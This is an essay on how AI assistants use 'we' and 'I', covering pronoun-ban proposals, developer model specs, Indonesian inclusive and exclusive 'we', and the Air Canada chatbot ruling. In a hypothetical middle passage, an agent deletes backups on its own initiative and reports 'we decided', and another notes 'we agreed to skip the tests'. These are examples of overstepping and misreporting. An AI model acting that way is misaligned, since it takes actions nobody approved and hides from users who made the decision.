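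An assistant that says "we can refund you" could be right about the policy but have no power to issue the refund. Replacing "we" with a list of who it includes, as in "the staff and I can refund you," makes this problem easier to notice. If the assistant can't issue refunds, it should say who can.

The clearest misuse of "we" is to present the assistant as human. In *the design choice to make ChatGPT sound like a human*, Levine accepts that people, like ChatGPT, draw statistical inferences from what others have said. But Levine had seen a peacock walk through a garden that morning, while ChatGPT will never see anything, and Levine asks why a designer would want to confuse people about this difference. Writing "People often find change hard" instead of "We often find change hard" avoids the confusion without making the sentence longer.

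The "we" in a mathematical explanation is harmless. If an assistant subtracts 1 from both sides of 3x + 1 = 7, divides by 3 and writes "we see that x is 2", a reader who has followed the steps does see that. The sentence doesn't commit the reader to anything, and few readers would take it as a claim that the assistant literally sees.

Refusals are the hardest to rewrite without "we" because the assistant may not know where a rule came from, or the company may want its instructions kept private. "I can't help with that here" is vague, but it doesn't attribute the decision to an invented group.

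### The case for dropping the first person

Some critics would go further and remove "I" as well. In 2023, ChatGPT apologised to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman by saying "I won't be able to help you with that request." FlowingData quotes a *New York Times* report in which Shneiderman says the reply should "clarify responsibility". He suggested stating instead that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. In *On AI Anthropomorphism*, an exchange with Michael Muller, Shneiderman argues that machines are not an "I" and should not pretend to be human. Muller replies that people have attributed some awareness or agency to many created beings, from the golem to those in Mary Shelley's work. That history may explain why a talking machine feels familiar, but it doesn't make the machine's statements about itself true.

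In *Ban LLMs Using First-Person Pronouns*, Munger (2023) argues that models should not call themselves "I" or use "we" for themselves and humans together. Munger thinks a model that passes for a person defrauds users emotionally, because they overestimate how much human intention lies behind the text. Munger wants the output of language models to be as obviously non-human as a list of Google search results, and proposes a short US law that would stop any model from calling itself "I" in a conversation with a US citizen.

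*Chatbots Are Not People* (Claypool, 2023), written for the consumer group Public Citizen, makes a more limited proposal. It would restrict and regulate first-person pronouns, human-like avatars, emojis and other expressions of emotion so that companies can't use them to gain unearned trust.

Munger concedes that a ban might not be technically feasible, but one seems feasible for at least some products. Claypool reports that Google was designing its conversational search page in 2023 to avoid "I". The marketing writer Seth Godin insisted that his blog's bot not say "I" either, "Because it's not me" (Seth's Blog, *The first person*, 2023). Readers of a personal blog could easily take the bot's "I" for Godin's, much as customers may take a company chatbot's "we" for the staff's.

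A more common objection is that the result would be stilted. In *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, Cooperman (2026) discussed this with ChatGPT, which gave "This language model cannot answer that" as the awkward alternative to "I don't know". Cooperman suggested leaving the speaker out of the sentence, as in "Try another approach". ChatGPT agreed that such replies were more precise, which is poor evidence because models tend to agree with their users, but Cooperman's versions are short and natural.

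However, they don't all do what Shneiderman wanted. Cooperman also suggests "Not an answerable question here", which no longer sounds like a person but doesn't show who decided that the question was unanswerable. A sentence with no subject can make a machine sound less human while making it less clear who is responsible.

It is also unclear how much a ban would reduce attachment. A commenter on Munger's essay thinks changing the pronoun would be cosmetic because most people want to treat AI as human. Claypool observes that even users who know they are talking to a machine can become entangled with it, so the pronoun is probably at most one cause among several. Another commenter hopes the rule would obstruct romance scams, but a criminal running an open model could ignore it. Munger admits that the proposal leaves countless problems unsolved and defends it as a first step, which is a fair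 reason to try it but doesn't show that it would work.

The case against "we" is stronger than the case against "I". ChatGPT defended its "I" to Cooperman by comparing it to a satnav that says "I have recalculated the route", which nobody takes as a claim to be conscious. The comparison works because only one device could have recalculated the route. If the satnav said "we have recalculated the route", the driver might reasonably ask who else was involved. Cooperman noticed this problem in the same conversation, when ChatGPT explained why "we allow chatbots to say 'I'" and so counted itself among those who allow it.

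### The case for keeping "we"

One argument for keeping "we" is that much of the work is joint. Suppose a user notices that two totals in a spreadsheet disagree, the assistant finds a duplicated row, and the user confirms that it is safe to delete. "We fixed it" is accurate, whereas "I fixed it" and "you fixed it" each leave out someone's contribution. If assistants couldn't say "we", they would have to list who did what, which is unnecessary detail for such a small fix.

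An assistant and a user might not share an intention in Bratman's sense, but people use "we" much more loosely than that. A taxi passenger who never agreed a plan with the driver can still tell a friend "we took the motorway", and the friend learns the route and isn't misled about anything important.

Human-like language may also do little harm. Akbulut and colleagues write that its effects are often benign, though their paper is mainly about the risks. Experiments have not shown that an assistant's "we" makes users more likely to follow bad advice.

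But saying "we" can also hide who made a decision. If an agent deletes some old backups on its own initiative and reports that "we decided to delete the old backups", a user who skims the message may assume that a colleague approved it. When somebody later needs the backups, the wording puts part of the blame on people who had no say. Another agent that takes over the task and finds "we agreed to skip the tests" in the notes could likewise mistake its predecessor's decision for the user's permission.

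These cases don't call for a ban on "we", but they make it hard to defend the word as a mere convenience. It is convenient in the spreadsheet example because everyone already knows who did what. When a report uses "we", a reader who wasn't there can't tell.

### Saying "we" only when it's true

The third option is to allow "we" only when the assistant belongs to the group or took part in the joint action, and otherwise to name the people meant. This allows "we fixed it" for the spreadsheet but rules out "as humans, we". It also rules out "our estimate is £600" until the user has accepted the figure.

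Proposals with "let's" don't state facts, so they need a slightly different test, which is whether both parties will do what the sentence proposes. "Let's check row 12" normally passes. Gemini's "Let's tackle this together" is more doubtful, because the tired user still has to do the work. "I can help you split this into smaller steps" is just as friendly and tells the user what the assistant will do.

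The rule is harder for a model to follow than a ban, which would only require avoiding a few words, because the model must know who took part, who approved and whom it may speak for. But an agent needs most of that knowledge anyway to give an honest report. When it doesn't know who approved something, it can write "I don't know who approved this", which is more useful than a "we" that hides that it doesn't know.

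Another objection is that a true "we" can still be manipulative. After helping a customer compare laptops for an hour, a sales assistant could accurately say "we've put so much work into this" to discourage them from leaving. The list test doesn't catch this because it checks whether a statement is true and authorised, not why the assistant says it. Developers need a separate rule against emotional pressure, and it should apply equally to "you've put so much work into this".

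This seems the best of the three options. It removes the statements that mislead people, and most of the rewrites in the table are about as short as the originals. Public Citizen's concerns are most persuasive for products aimed at children or lonely people. A stricter rule could make sense there, because even an accurate "we" might encourage an attachment the product can't return.

### When a language has two words for "we"

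An assistant writing in English can leave it unclear whether "we" includes the user. In Indonesian it has to choose between the inclusive *kita* and the exclusive *kami*. It would obviously use *kami* to promise a refund, since the customer isn't paying the refund, and *kita* for "let's check row 12".

Urakova's question about native speakers is harder in Indonesian. If an assistant corrects an Indonesian user's Indonesian with *kita*, it counts both itself and the user as speakers of the language. If it uses *kami*, it counts itself as a speaker but excludes the user, who grew up speaking the language. "Indonesian speakers say it this way" avoids both problems.

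Translation can add a claim that the original didn't make. A company might write "we need to confirm your address" in English without deciding whether the customer has to help. A model translating this into Indonesian has to choose between *kami*, which excludes the customer, and *kita*, which includes them and would suggest that they share the task. Some Indonesian speakers hear *kita* as simply the informal word, so a model that chose it to sound friendly could include the customer by accident. Companies could avoid this by naming the person or department that will do the work.

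### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's guidance is clearer about honesty and authority than about pronouns. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the Model Spec of October 2026 now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that the model's style should now depend more on what users prefer. Users could presumably get more of a companionable "we" if they like it, or less if they find it irritating.

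An earlier OpenAI post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, describes that version's default style as warm, empathetic and helpful. One section of that version was titled "Seek the truth together", which presents the user and the assistant as partners in an inquiry but doesn't tell the model to say "we".

Two principles in the current Spec apply more directly to a false "we". The first, as Newsroom America summarises it, is that the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of. An agent that writes "we shipped the fix" after working alone is not being truthful about what it did. The second, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, is that GPT should not treat its prediction of a user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. An agent that writes "we've decided" because it expects the user to agree would be doing that.

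It is harder to say whom the model speaks for, because one conversation can involve several parties. In the 2025 version, OpenAI warned that users may not know about a developer's messages to the model, and that their goals may differ from the developer's. For example, a shop might want to sell an extended warranty that the customer doesn't need. If its chatbot says "we want the best protection for your laptop", the customer may think the chatbot is on their side, though the shop wrote its instructions. The same version gave the model's own messages no authority as instructions, so if an assistant writes "we agreed to delete these files", that sentence alone doesn't give it permission to delete them later.

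Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, companies can give the model another name and personality, such as that of a travel company's assistant. But Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even if the company instructs it to. Claude can therefore say "we at the travel company" when speaking for the company, but it can't use that phrase to convince a customer that a person is typing.

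These are general principles, not rules about "we", and a model may not follow them. KIberblick notes OpenAI's warning that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A company that cares about the distinction should state it in the system prompt, for example by telling the assistant to name whoever approved a decision and never to promise a refund it can't issue.

### Who answers for a company's chatbot

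Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* describes a Canadian case in which a company's chatbot made a promise that the company didn't want to keep. Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot suggested that customers could apply for its reduced bereavement fare retroactively. Employees later told Moffatt that the airline didn't allow this, and Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the two fares. According to Business Law Today, Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to the bereavement travel page.

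In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled in Moffatt's favour. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). It called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it, finding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

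According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the ruling rested on five findings: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its chatbot's information was untrue or misleading, the airline was negligent in giving it, Moffatt relied on it, and Moffatt lost money as a result. None of these findings depends on which pronoun the chatbot used. "We can refund you", "I can refund you" and "You can claim a refund" could all mislead a customer in the same way, so a company can't escape responsibility by having its chatbot avoid "we".

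The case is a limited guide to other disputes because decisions of a small-claims tribunal don't bind the courts. This tribunal also seems to have heard no evidence about who designed the chatbot, so the ruling doesn't settle how a company and its AI supplier should share the cost of a mistake. "We" can also leave a customer unsure whom to pursue. If a travel agency's assistant says "we'll refund your flight", the refund could be due from the agency or the airline, and naming the one responsible would save the customer from finding out.

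Other laws require companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine. A California law of 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, and a clear disclosure protects the operator from liability. The law is narrower than Claypool's description of it, which says that bots in commercial transactions and political campaigns must always disclose that they are bots. A second California law, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to give a clear notice if a reasonable person could otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human.

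The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a broader duty that it set to start on 2 August 2026. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. Under any of these laws, "as humans, we" is risky for a chatbot whose users might not realise it is an AI. After a clear notice, the phrase is still false but less likely to make users think a person is typing. A notice doesn't help with "we can refund you", because a customer who knows the speaker is an AI still can't tell whether the company has authorised the promise.
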